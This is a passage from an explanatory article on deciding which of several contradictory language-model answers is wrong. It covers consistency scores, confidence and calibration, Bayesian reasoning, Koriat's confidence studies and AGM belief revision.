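# Deciding which of several contradictory model answers is wrong

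## What does a contradiction between answers prove, and what does it leave open?

A large language model, which is trained on text to predict the next words, works out each answer separately, and nothing in that process makes its answers consistent. When several answers cannot all be true, at least one is wrong, and we can know this without an answer key. It is harder to find out which answers are wrong. Philosophers of science and computer scientists worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed, and some of the methods now used for models are based on theirs.

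A small example comes from Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Macaw, a question-answering model, answers yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and yes to "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Three statements, each true or false, allow eight combinations. Logic forbids only one of the eight, and Macaw's answers are that one. Changing any single answer leads out of it:

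| | A sparrow is a bird | Birds have feet | A sparrow has feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw's answers | yes | yes | no |
| Change the first | **no** | yes | no |
| Change the second | yes | **no** | no |
| Change the third | yes | yes | **yes** |

Most readers will pick the bottom row at once because they have seen sparrows. If invented words replace the familiar ones (a dax is a wug, wugs have feet, a dax has no feet), they no longer have a preference, although the logic is the same. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues built for such cases, therefore also uses the model's probability for each answer, which logic does not supply.

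The contradiction also doesn't show how many answers are wrong, only that at least one is. Besides the three combinations in the table, four more are consistent, and they differ from Macaw's answers in two places or in all three, so all three answers may be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) write in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that when two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, "but we cannot know which one, a priori".

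The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in physics early in the twentieth century. A physicist derives a prediction from a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, and when the prediction fails, any of them may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that the sun had only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. This time the error was in Newton's mechanics, and Einstein's general relativity eventually provided a satisfactory explanation.

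### When the rule is wrong

Suppose a model answers that a penguin is a bird, that birds fly, and that a penguin does not fly. These answers have the same form as the sparrow answers, yet most people would defend all three, because "birds fly" ordinarily means that birds generally do. The mistake is to read it as a rule without exceptions.

This matters in practice because the rule often comes from the researcher and isn't among the answers being checked. For *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) took most of their rules from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, turning entries such as "dogs have tails" into if-then rules. They note that these rules may fail for particular animals and plants. Mitchell and colleagues later got more accurate answers when a second model estimated the links between answers than when they applied the hand-collected rules rigidly, a hint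 that the rules were partly at fault.

Answers that seem to contradict each other sometimes don't. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase forecasting questions and checked the results by hand, but they acknowledge that some paraphrases might still describe a different event. Under Aristotle's version of the law of non-contradiction, the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of a subject *at the same time and in the same respect*. Two different answers about who a company's chief executive is therefore do not contradict each other if one was true in 2019 and the other in 2026.

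### Contradictories and contraries

Rejecting one of two conflicting answers establishes the other only if they are *contradictories*, pairs of which exactly one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". *Contraries* cannot both be true but may both be false. For example, "The dog is black all over" and "The dog is white all over" are both false if the dog is brown.

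Cheng, Li and colleagues report a pair of contradictories in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025). LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Rejecting either answer means accepting the other. Open questions tend to produce contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Asked for the first capital city of Australia, a model in experiments by Mitchell and colleagues offered Canberra, Sydney and Inverell as candidates, along with the correct answer, Melbourne. Someone who saw only "Canberra" and "Sydney" would be choosing between two wrong answers.

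Some pairs of statements look like contradictories but can both be false. Aristotle noted that "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false if Socrates does not exist. Two model answers can both be false for the same reason when the question is about an invented person or book.

Automatic tools blur the distinction between contradictories and contraries, which can both be false. An *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two sentences and classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines "contradiction" to mean that if the first sentence is true, the second must be false. Contraries also meet this definition, so the label alone doesn't justify accepting one sentence because the other is false.

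### Detecting, tracing, blaming, repairing

Dealing with contradictions involves four tasks. *Detecting* a contradiction is showing that a set of answers cannot all be true. *Tracing* it is finding the answers involved, such as the three about sparrows among three hundred about animals. *Blame assignment* is deciding which of those answers is wrong, and *repair* is changing or withdrawing answers until no contradiction remains. When a repair changes an answer from true to false or the reverse, the change is called a *flip*.

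There are still many contradictions to detect. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways, such as with double negation or the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The reasoning model o4-mini did so for 96.9%. Newer models do tend to answer more consistently across different framings of a question, as *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) found for 26 models on a test of high-school statistics.

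Gu and Chen had an answer key, so their results also show which answers were wrong, which the contradictions alone could not. GPT-5.4-mini answered the original question, its double negation, or both incorrectly in 15.4% of cases. It got only 1.1% of the originals wrong, so in more than nine of every ten failures, only the answer to the double negation was wrong.

A program can resolve a contradiction by changing a correct answer, which leaves the set of answers more consistent but less accurate. Kassner and colleagues used a program that flips answers to break as few rules as possible, giving more weight to the more important rules. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. Its other answers, such as that rats catch mice and have tails, each gave weak support to the idea that rats are cats. That support added up, and the program flipped the correct answer.

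Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that a model could, without contradicting itself, describe a world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. They ask a model to put pairs of people, events or places in order, and measure inconsistency as the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make an overall order possible. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, changing any one of the three answers is enough. The result is the distance to the nearest consistent order, which may not be the true one. The same formula gives the ordinary error rate when the researchers supply the true order and require the answers to match it.

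### Basic terms and the consistency score

In this field, a *belief* is a statement a model asserts when asked about it. The word doesn't imply an inner life. Kassner and colleagues store each belief as a sentence, a label and a weight, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The weight is the model's *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 for how sure it is. Researchers get this number in three main ways, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025): from the probabilities the model gives to its words, from agreement among repeated answers, or by asking the model to state it.

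*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, answers with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A model can be well calibrated for one kind of confidence and poorly calibrated for another, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the different kinds as interchangeable. Measuring calibration requires judging whether each answer is correct. A *label-free* method uses no answers known to be correct, so it cannot check the calibration it relies on, though someone may have checked it on other questions.

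A *constraint* is a rule that links the truth of several statements, such as "if X is a bird, X has feet". A set of answers must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one for a penalty equal to that constraint's weight.

The *consistency score* is the share of applicable if-then constraints that a set of answers satisfies. A constraint applies when the model believes its "if" part, and the answers violate it when the model does not also believe the "then" part. Kassner and colleagues write the score as 1 − τ, where τ is the number of violated constraints divided by the number that apply. Take five constraints and a model's beliefs about sparrows:

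| If a sparrow… | then it… | "If" part believed? | "Then" part believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | has feet | yes | no |
| is a bird | has wings | yes | yes |
| is a bird | is not a fish | yes | yes |
| lays eggs | is an animal | yes | yes |
| is a fish | has gills | no | (does not apply) |

Four constraints apply and the answers violate one, so τ = 1/4 and the score is 0.75. Changing "a sparrow has feet" to true raises the score to 4/4, or 1. Changing "a sparrow is a bird" to false instead means the first three constraints no longer apply, which leaves only the rule about eggs and a score of 1/1, also 1. A correct set of answers and an incorrect one therefore both get a perfect score. A system that only maximized the score could deny nearly everything, since a rule can't be violated when its "if" part is false. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules that run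 backwards (if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or some other animal with a tail).

Papers also use "consistency" for other quantities. Gu and Chen count a group of questions as consistent only if every answer in it is correct, so their measure requires an answer key.

### When nobody can check the answers

The sparrow example is a little artificial, because anyone can look up the answer. The problem becomes serious when a model is better at a task than the people who supervise it, or when the truth is not yet available. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, but in some positions it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Large differences were rare. Across 200,000 positions, evaluations on a scale from −1 to 1 differed by more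 than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Even a grandmaster may be unable to tell which of two conflicting evaluations is closer to the truth, though a beginner can see that they conflict.

The researchers found similar contradictions in forecasts and legal judgements. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 1, but GPT-4's forecasts missed that total by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of question pairs. A contradiction between numbers leaves more possibilities open than one between yes and no, because the error can lie in either forecast or be split between them. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it after the researchers made the criminal record worse. These models are old, but the difficulty of telling which answer is wrong does not depend on their age, because there is no answer key when the outcome is years away or lawyers themselves disagree.

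A lack of contradictions is only weak evidence that the answers are correct. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in many altered forms and compared the answers' agreement with their correctness. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had high agreement, and in most of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time, so a search for contradictions would not catch the error.

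Disagreement was still a strong warning sign, since the odds of error were about eight times higher where agreement was low. But the answer under test was right in 1,577 of the 2,378 low-agreement cases, or about two in three. Discarding every contested answer would therefore have thrown out about two right answers for each wrong one.

### Evidence that needs no answer key

Identifying the wrong answer requires evidence beyond the contradiction itself. The most obvious evidence is the model's confidence. If the model is much more confident in one answer than in the other, the lower-confidence answer is more suspect, provided that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

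Other answers can also help show which one is wrong. In tests by Kassner and colleagues, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Giving up "plant" would have clashed with further answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the program correctly rejected "vertebrate". *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) argues more generally that confidence in a single answer captures only surface agreement, and that a robust belief shows in coherent answers about neighbouring facts. Both the number of links and their strength matter, so many weak links can outweigh a good answer, as they did when the rat became a cat.

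A system may also keep a record of why it accepted each answer. If it accepted "a sparrow has no feet" because of an earlier answer that a sparrow is a fish, then rejecting the earlier answer removes the support for the later one, without a separate check on whether sparrows have feet.

An answer from a company's own register usually deserves more trust than one from an old forum post. A newer document may also report a change that happened after the older one. In that case both documents may have been right when they were written, and the system needs to update the old answer without treating it as a mistake.

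## Is the more confident of two conflicting answers usually the right one?

Probability theory supports keeping the answer the model is more confident in, and in most experiments this rule does better than a coin toss. The margin is often small, though, and on some questions the rule picks the wrong answer more often than the right one.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a model answers "true" to "An albatross is an organism" with confidence 0.8, and also answers "true" to "An albatross is not an organism" with confidence 0.6. Exactly one of these answers is right. Suppose also that both confidences are calibrated and that the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. In 100 such pairs of questions we would then expect these results:

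| | Negated question: right answer | Negated question: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain question: right answer** | 48 | 32 |
| **Plain question: wrong answer** | 12 | 8 |

The answers contradict each other only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 32 + 12 = 44 pairs. In 32 of those 44, or 73%, the answer to the plain question is the right one. Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

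P(plain answer right, given the contradiction) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

Here 0.8 is the chance that the plain answer is right before taking the contradiction into account. If it is right, a contradiction arises only when the negated answer is wrong, which has a chance of 0.4. The calculation is shorter in odds. 0.8 is 4 to 1 and 0.6 is 1.5 to 1, and dividing the first by the second gives about 2.67 to 1, which is again 73%. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which is why many methods use *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p).

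The figures change when both answers may be wrong. Suppose one reply names Canberra as Australia's first capital, with confidence 0.8, and another names Sydney, with confidence 0.6. The contradiction now rules out only the 48 cases in 100 in which both would be right. Of the remaining 52, Canberra is right in 62%, Sydney in 23% and neither in 15%. Both replies are in fact wrong, because the first capital was Melbourne.

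The same reasoning works for three answers. Suppose Macaw had confidence 0.9 that a sparrow is a bird, 0.95 that birds have feet and 0.6 that a sparrow has no feet. The chance that all three are right would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.513, and logic rules that case out. The remaining probability is 0.487, and dividing each answer's original chance of error by it gives the new one:

| Answer | Chance of error before | Chance of error after |
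|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | 10% | 21% |
| Birds have feet | 5% | 10% |
| A sparrow has no feet | 40% | 82% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because more than one answer may be wrong. The contradiction roughly doubles every answer's chance of error but doesn't change how the answers rank, so which one is most likely to be wrong depends only on the confidences. Programs that repair hundreds of linked answers add up the confidences of all of them.

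### What the rule takes for granted

The rule works for picking an answer as long as the confidences are in the right order. If a model reports 0.99 where it should report 0.8, and 0.9 where it should report 0.6, the rule still picks the same answer, although the reported confidences no longer give the 73%. But the order has to hold across the questions being compared, so an answer with confidence 0.8 on one question must actually be more likely to be right than an answer with confidence 0.6 on the other.

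Whether the errors are independent mainly affects the percentages. If plain answers in such pairs are right 80% of the time and negated ones 60%, the plain answer is still more likely to be right when the two conflict, even if their errors are related, but the probability can be anywhere from 67% to 100%. Related errors are a bigger problem when a single misconception makes the model both wrong and confident, because the 80% figure then doesn't hold for the questions that the misconception affects. They also mislead anyone who counts repeated answers as separate evidence, since the answers may all repeat one mistake.

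A model's confidence can be well calibrated on average and still not show which of two conflicting answers is right. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, which makes it perfectly calibrated. But if it gives two different answers to the same question, both have the same confidence, so picking the more confident answer is impossible.

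That model's confidence would still help when the answers to an easy question and a hard one contradict each other. The sparrow contradiction involves answers to three different questions, whereas Canberra and Sydney are conflicting answers to the same question. Confidence can be a good guide in one of these situations and a poor guide in the other.

### Where the number comes from

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, usually averaged so that length alone does not lower the score. It depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took fixed answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the token probability of each after different prompts. It evaluated these probabilities by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence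 than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token probability scored 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

This matters when the conflicting answers come from different prompts. Kim and Kang also compared two answers that the same model gave to the same question under two prompts. When they scored both answers under one of those prompts, the answer from that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than the other. When they scored both after the bare question, the difference was only 0.008.

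Reasoning can even reverse the link between confidence and correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with reasoning that can be switched on or off. In a formula combining six signs of correctness, a high token probability counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. A likely explanation is that a reasoning model settles on its answer before writing it down, so the probability of the final words shows how firmly it has settled.

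*Stated confidence* is often too coarse to separate two answers. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) note in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* that, in their earlier work, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets. A related method, *P(True)*, produces a finer scale by asking the model whether an answer is correct and reading the probability it gives to "true".

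With both methods, a model's confidence in an answer depends partly on whose answer it seems to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own. Calibration improved when they were presented as the user's. When a model's answer conflicts with a user's, it therefore makes sense to present both in the same way.

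*Agreement* among repeated samples needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it costs many extra queries.

The last method, *direct comparison*, is to ask the model which of two answers it trusts more. Shrivastava and colleagues showed models pairs of questions with the models' answers and asked which question they were more confident of having answered correctly. Because the replies were sometimes circular, the researchers converted them into scores using methods for ranking tournament players, such as chess's Elo ratings. They tested five models from 2024 or earlier on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They scored each method by the accuracy of the answers that remained after the least confident ones were dropped, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Direct comparison beat stated confidence by 3.5% on average and a method based on repeated samples by 1.7%, though repeated sampling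 did slightly better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers paired questions at random, so they did not test whether the method works when the two answers contradict each other.

### When the answers compete for the same question

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. *Self-consistency* is the practice of taking the most common answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead weighted each answer's vote by a rescaled version of the model's confidence in it. They drew 30 answers per question from nine open models, on four sets of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions. They also paired every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. This comparison is very similar to choosing between two conflicting answers.

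| Source of confidence | Calibration error (0 is perfect) | Right answer has higher confidence | Ordinary votes needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated source of confidence scores was the worst at choosing the right answer. Even P(True), the best at choosing, gave the right answer the higher score in only about five pairs out of eight. Still, with ten samples per question, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by about 1% and saved nearly half the samples. In a test with one model on mathematics problems, the answer with higher confidence was right more often as the gap between the two confidences grew.

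Two doctoral students looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without knowing the model's confidence scores or the correct answers. They found such signs in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence.

Althoubi later found no reliable benefit from weighting votes. The study tested 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight open models and five sets of questions, with eight answers per question. None beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote differed from the majority vote in only about 1,000 of 65,576 cases, and it was right in 56.3% of those. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an advantage of a few percentage points can reduce the average number of samples needed and still be too small to stand out in 280 separate comparisons.

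Kim and Kang tested stated confidence more directly, by giving models an answer and asking how likely it was to be correct. On average, models rated the right answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one taken from another model's mistakes. In 46% of pairs the model gave both answers the same number, and in 22% it gave the wrong answer the higher number. When the numbers differed, the right answer got the higher one about six times in ten. Wording could affect confidence more than correctness did. On one set of trivia questions, replacing a correct answer with a more standard form of it raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average gap between right and wrong answers.

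A model that had answered a question wrongly also gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Stated confidence was lower for answers that were obviously out of place, averaging only 0.183 for the reference answer to some other question. It is less useful for detecting plausible mistakes, which are the ones people most need help with.

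### When the answers belong to different questions

Confidence is a better guide when the questions differ in difficulty. Althoubi found that agreement among eight samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96 for two sizes of Qwen3, with and without reasoning. If a model always answers that a sparrow is a bird but wavers on whether it has feet, that is good evidence for doubting its answer about feet. However, these figures come from comparing right and wrong answers in general, and the answers in a contradiction may be harder to tell apart.

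Lucky guesses limit how well any measure can separate right answers from wrong ones. On a test with four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and nothing distinguishes those guesses from its wrong ones. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of one set of difficult science questions right. Althoubi calculates that if it guessed whenever it didn't have the answer, it got only 18.1% of the questions right without guessing. The highest possible AUROC would then be 0.735 rather than 1, which makes the 0.605 that agreement achieved less poor.

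Models' behaviour also seems to depend on an internal form of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then let them decline to answer. Low confidence predicted which questions the models would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the alternative explanations. When the researchers added a pattern of internal activity typical of confident answers to Gemma 3 27B, the model declined less often, and the opposite pattern made it decline more often. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability did, and both carried only part of the information the researchers could read from the model's internal activity. Better measures of confidence than these two may therefore be possible.

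A model can contradict something it knows without losing confidence. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description, where one decisive fact ruled out one of them. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason only briefly, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. More reasoning cut the error rate to 6.2%.

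Here the wrong answer was the one that required combining facts, much as the double negation usually went wrong in Gu and Chen's tests. The three uncertainty measures that Hu and colleagues tried on Llama 3.1 8B hardly detected the wrong answer, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58. A program that checked the answers against full profiles of both scientists reached 0.987, but it had evidence that the other methods lacked.

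### Confident errors that recur

Repeated sampling exposes a mistake only if the model doesn't repeat it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed coursework in which 53 students each drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 or its smaller versions. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Agreement correlated with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.59.

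GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but gained the least from that consistency. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with at least 80% agreement for every student who tested it, so these errors weren't due to one student's prompt. For several questions, all 50 samples gave the same wrong answer every time. Ding cautions that a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

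Some of this agreement came from the position of the options, not their content. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini settled on the same content in every order for only 35% of them. Both models tested chose option D less often than chance would predict, regardless of its content. Shuffling the options between samples would keep a preference for one position from being mistaken for confidence.

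Newer models did better in a smaller test of 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, and 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation was 0.44 and 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong, so agreement is not necessarily a better signal of correctness in a more capable model.

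Reasoning makes contradictions between a model's samples rarer, but when the model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree on the error. Althoubi found that turning on Qwen3's reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of its samples were right from 37% to 14%. It also made any two wrong answers to the same question more likely to be identical, typically by 13 percentage points.

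Asking a different model doesn't fully solve the problem, because two models can make the same mistake. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and on 10 of those 14 they chose the same wrong option. Their general preferences among the options alone would have produced about five such matches. Anyone who treats the two models as independent will overestimate how much their agreement proves.

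### Koriat's pairs of people

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat found the same pattern in people. Participants worked alone, choosing between two options and rating their confidence. Koriat then paired them in the analysis and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. He first put the confidence scores on a common scale so that habitually confident people would not always be chosen.

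On a visual task with ordinary items, this method got 69.9% right, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident of three people raised the figure to 71.9%. Koriat then used pairs of lines and shapes that included many misleading ones, for which most people chose the wrong answer:

| | More confident member | Better member overall | Less confident member |
|---|---|---|---|
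| Items most people got right | 85.9% | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Items most people got wrong | 19.9% | 26.6% | 31.9% |

On the misleading items, the less confident person was right more often. Choosing the more confident answer instead of the less confident one gained 6.6 points on the ordinary items and lost 12.0 on the misleading ones. At those rates, the rule helps overall as long as no more than about a third of the items are misleading.

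Koriat's explanation is that people answer a question using clues that they largely share, and they feel more confident the more consistently those clues support one answer. When most of the clues support the correct answer, as when people are asked whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident person is likely to be right. The more confident person is more likely to be wrong when most of the clues support a common mistake, as when people are asked whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney.

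Asking the same people the same questions a week later helped much less than adding a second person. Choosing each person's more confident answer raised accuracy on ordinary items from 81.2% to 82.5% but made no clear difference on misleading ones. One person's two answers were far more strongly correlated (0.63) than the answers of two people (0.02). Repeated samples from one model are more like one person answering twice than two people answering once.

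In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), pairs of people answered questions separately, then discussed them and agreed on a joint answer. Discussion improved accuracy on questions that individuals usually got right and lowered it on questions that they usually got wrong. Both effects were stronger than when the more confident member's answer was simply picked. Discussion also made the pairs more confident in those errors. Koriat notes that reasoning problems can be different, because a sound argument can win over even a confident opponent.

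Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six language models on a task that resembles the misleading items. The models were given three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, so the obvious clue to age was misleading. Across more than 2,000 individual judgements, stated confidence correlated negatively with correctness for GPT-4o (−0.27), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14). The correlation was about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and slightly positive for Claude Fable 5 (+0.12).

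Lee used only three texts, picked because they defy stereotypes, so these numbers show that the rule can fail but not how often it does. Koriat's explanation doesn't cover every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76% of the matches right when it saw the texts without context, yet over the whole experiment it was still more confident when wrong.

### When the rule can be trusted

Both confidence scores should come from the same method, with the same wording around each answer and no sign of who gave it. A wide gap between the scores deserves more trust than a narrow one, and a tie should count as no evidence. When the conflicting answers are to different questions, agreement among samples is the best-supported measure of confidence. When they are to the same question, P(True) did best in the comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues, but its advantage is too small to justify discarding an answer on P(True)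 alone if a mistake would be serious.

Before trusting the more confident answer, someone should also check that the same model's right answers tend to get higher confidence on similar questions with known answers. Results from one model only partly carry over to another. Althoubi fitted a combined measure of confidence to one family of models and applied it to another. The measure usually still ranked answers well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86 in five of six cases. But in one of these transfers the calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a measure fitted to the family being tested. After such a transfer, it is safer to use the confidences to rank answers than to calculate a figure such as 73% from them. A similar problem arises in systems with a memory that weight statements by the past reliability of their sources.

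The hardest condition to check is that the question does not mislead most of the people or models who try it. Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asked in The Psychologist whether any cues could identify misleading questions in advance, because it would be best to follow the least confident person on those. High agreement does not identify them, because it occurs with both common knowledge and common mistakes. Choosing the more confident answer is therefore a reasonable default for ordinary questions, but a poor one when a familiar association points to the wrong answer.

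## What do theories of belief revision say about which belief to give up?

Logicians have asked what conditions a rational change of belief must meet, whatever the beliefs are about. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied how to remove a statement from a body of beliefs and how to add one. Their theory, known by their initials as AGM, rules out many bad ways of resolving a contradiction, but which belief to give up still depends on a ranking that logic does not supply.

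### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set*, written K, which contains every logical consequence of its members. Nobody actually holds that many beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi read the set as everything a person is committed to believing.

There are three kinds of change. *Expansion*, K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. The *Levi identity* builds revision from the other two:

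K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

To accept that sparrows have no feet, we first stop believing that they have feet and then add the new sentence. Six basic postulates govern the result:

| Postulate | Requirement for the revised beliefs |
|---|---|
| Closure | They include everything that follows from them |
| Success | They include the new sentence |
| Inclusion | They contain nothing that the old beliefs and the new sentence don't jointly imply |
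| Vacuity | If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, all of those stay |
| Consistency | They are consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent wordings of the new sentence give the same result |

Language models already have trouble with the last of these, since they often answer a reworded question differently.

### A contraction worked through

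Suppose someone believes that a sparrow is a bird and that it has feet. If we consider only these two matters and count equivalent sentences once, the belief set has seven members besides logical truths. One of them is "if it is a bird, it has feet", which, in the strict logical sense of "if", is false only for a bird without feet.

Now remove "it has feet". Deleting that sentence alone achieves nothing, because "it is a bird" and "if it is a bird, it has feet" would bring it straight back. Logicians therefore look for *remainders*, the largest subsets of K that no longer imply the rejected sentence. Here there are two:

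| Belief about a sparrow | Remainder A | Remainder B |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bird | kept | – |
| It has feet | – | – |
| It is a bird and has feet | – | – |
| It is a bird or has feet | kept | – |
| If it is a bird, it has feet | – | kept |
| If it has feet, it is a bird | kept | kept |
| It is a bird exactly if it has feet | – | kept |

Each remainder keeps three of the seven beliefs, and adding back any of the others would make the set imply "it has feet" again. All the remainders lose the same number of beliefs, so we can't choose between them by counting losses. AGM uses a *selection function* to pick the best remainder or remainders, and the contracted set contains the beliefs that all the chosen ones share.

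The Levi identity then adds "it has no feet". If the function picked A, the person now believes that a sparrow is a bird without feet. If it picked B, the person concludes that a sparrow isn't a bird. If it picked both, only "if it has feet, it is a bird" was left after the contraction, and the person has no opinion on whether a sparrow is a bird.

In larger belief sets, both extremes cause trouble when the new sentence contradicts old beliefs. Always picking a single remainder leaves the person with an opinion on every question the language can express, including ones they had never considered, while always picking all the remainders leaves only the new sentence and its consequences.

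An operation satisfies AGM's six basic contraction postulates if and only if some selection function produces it. All three results for the sparrow are therefore rational by the theory's standards. The postulates define the range of acceptable revisions, and a mechanism from outside logic has to pick one (Aravanis, 2025, *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*).

### Entrenchment decides what goes

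Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature usually explain more than single observations do, so when a law and an observation conflict, we should usually give up the observation.

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example with three beliefs:

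1. John was born in Portugal.
2. Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
3. John and Pedro are compatriots.

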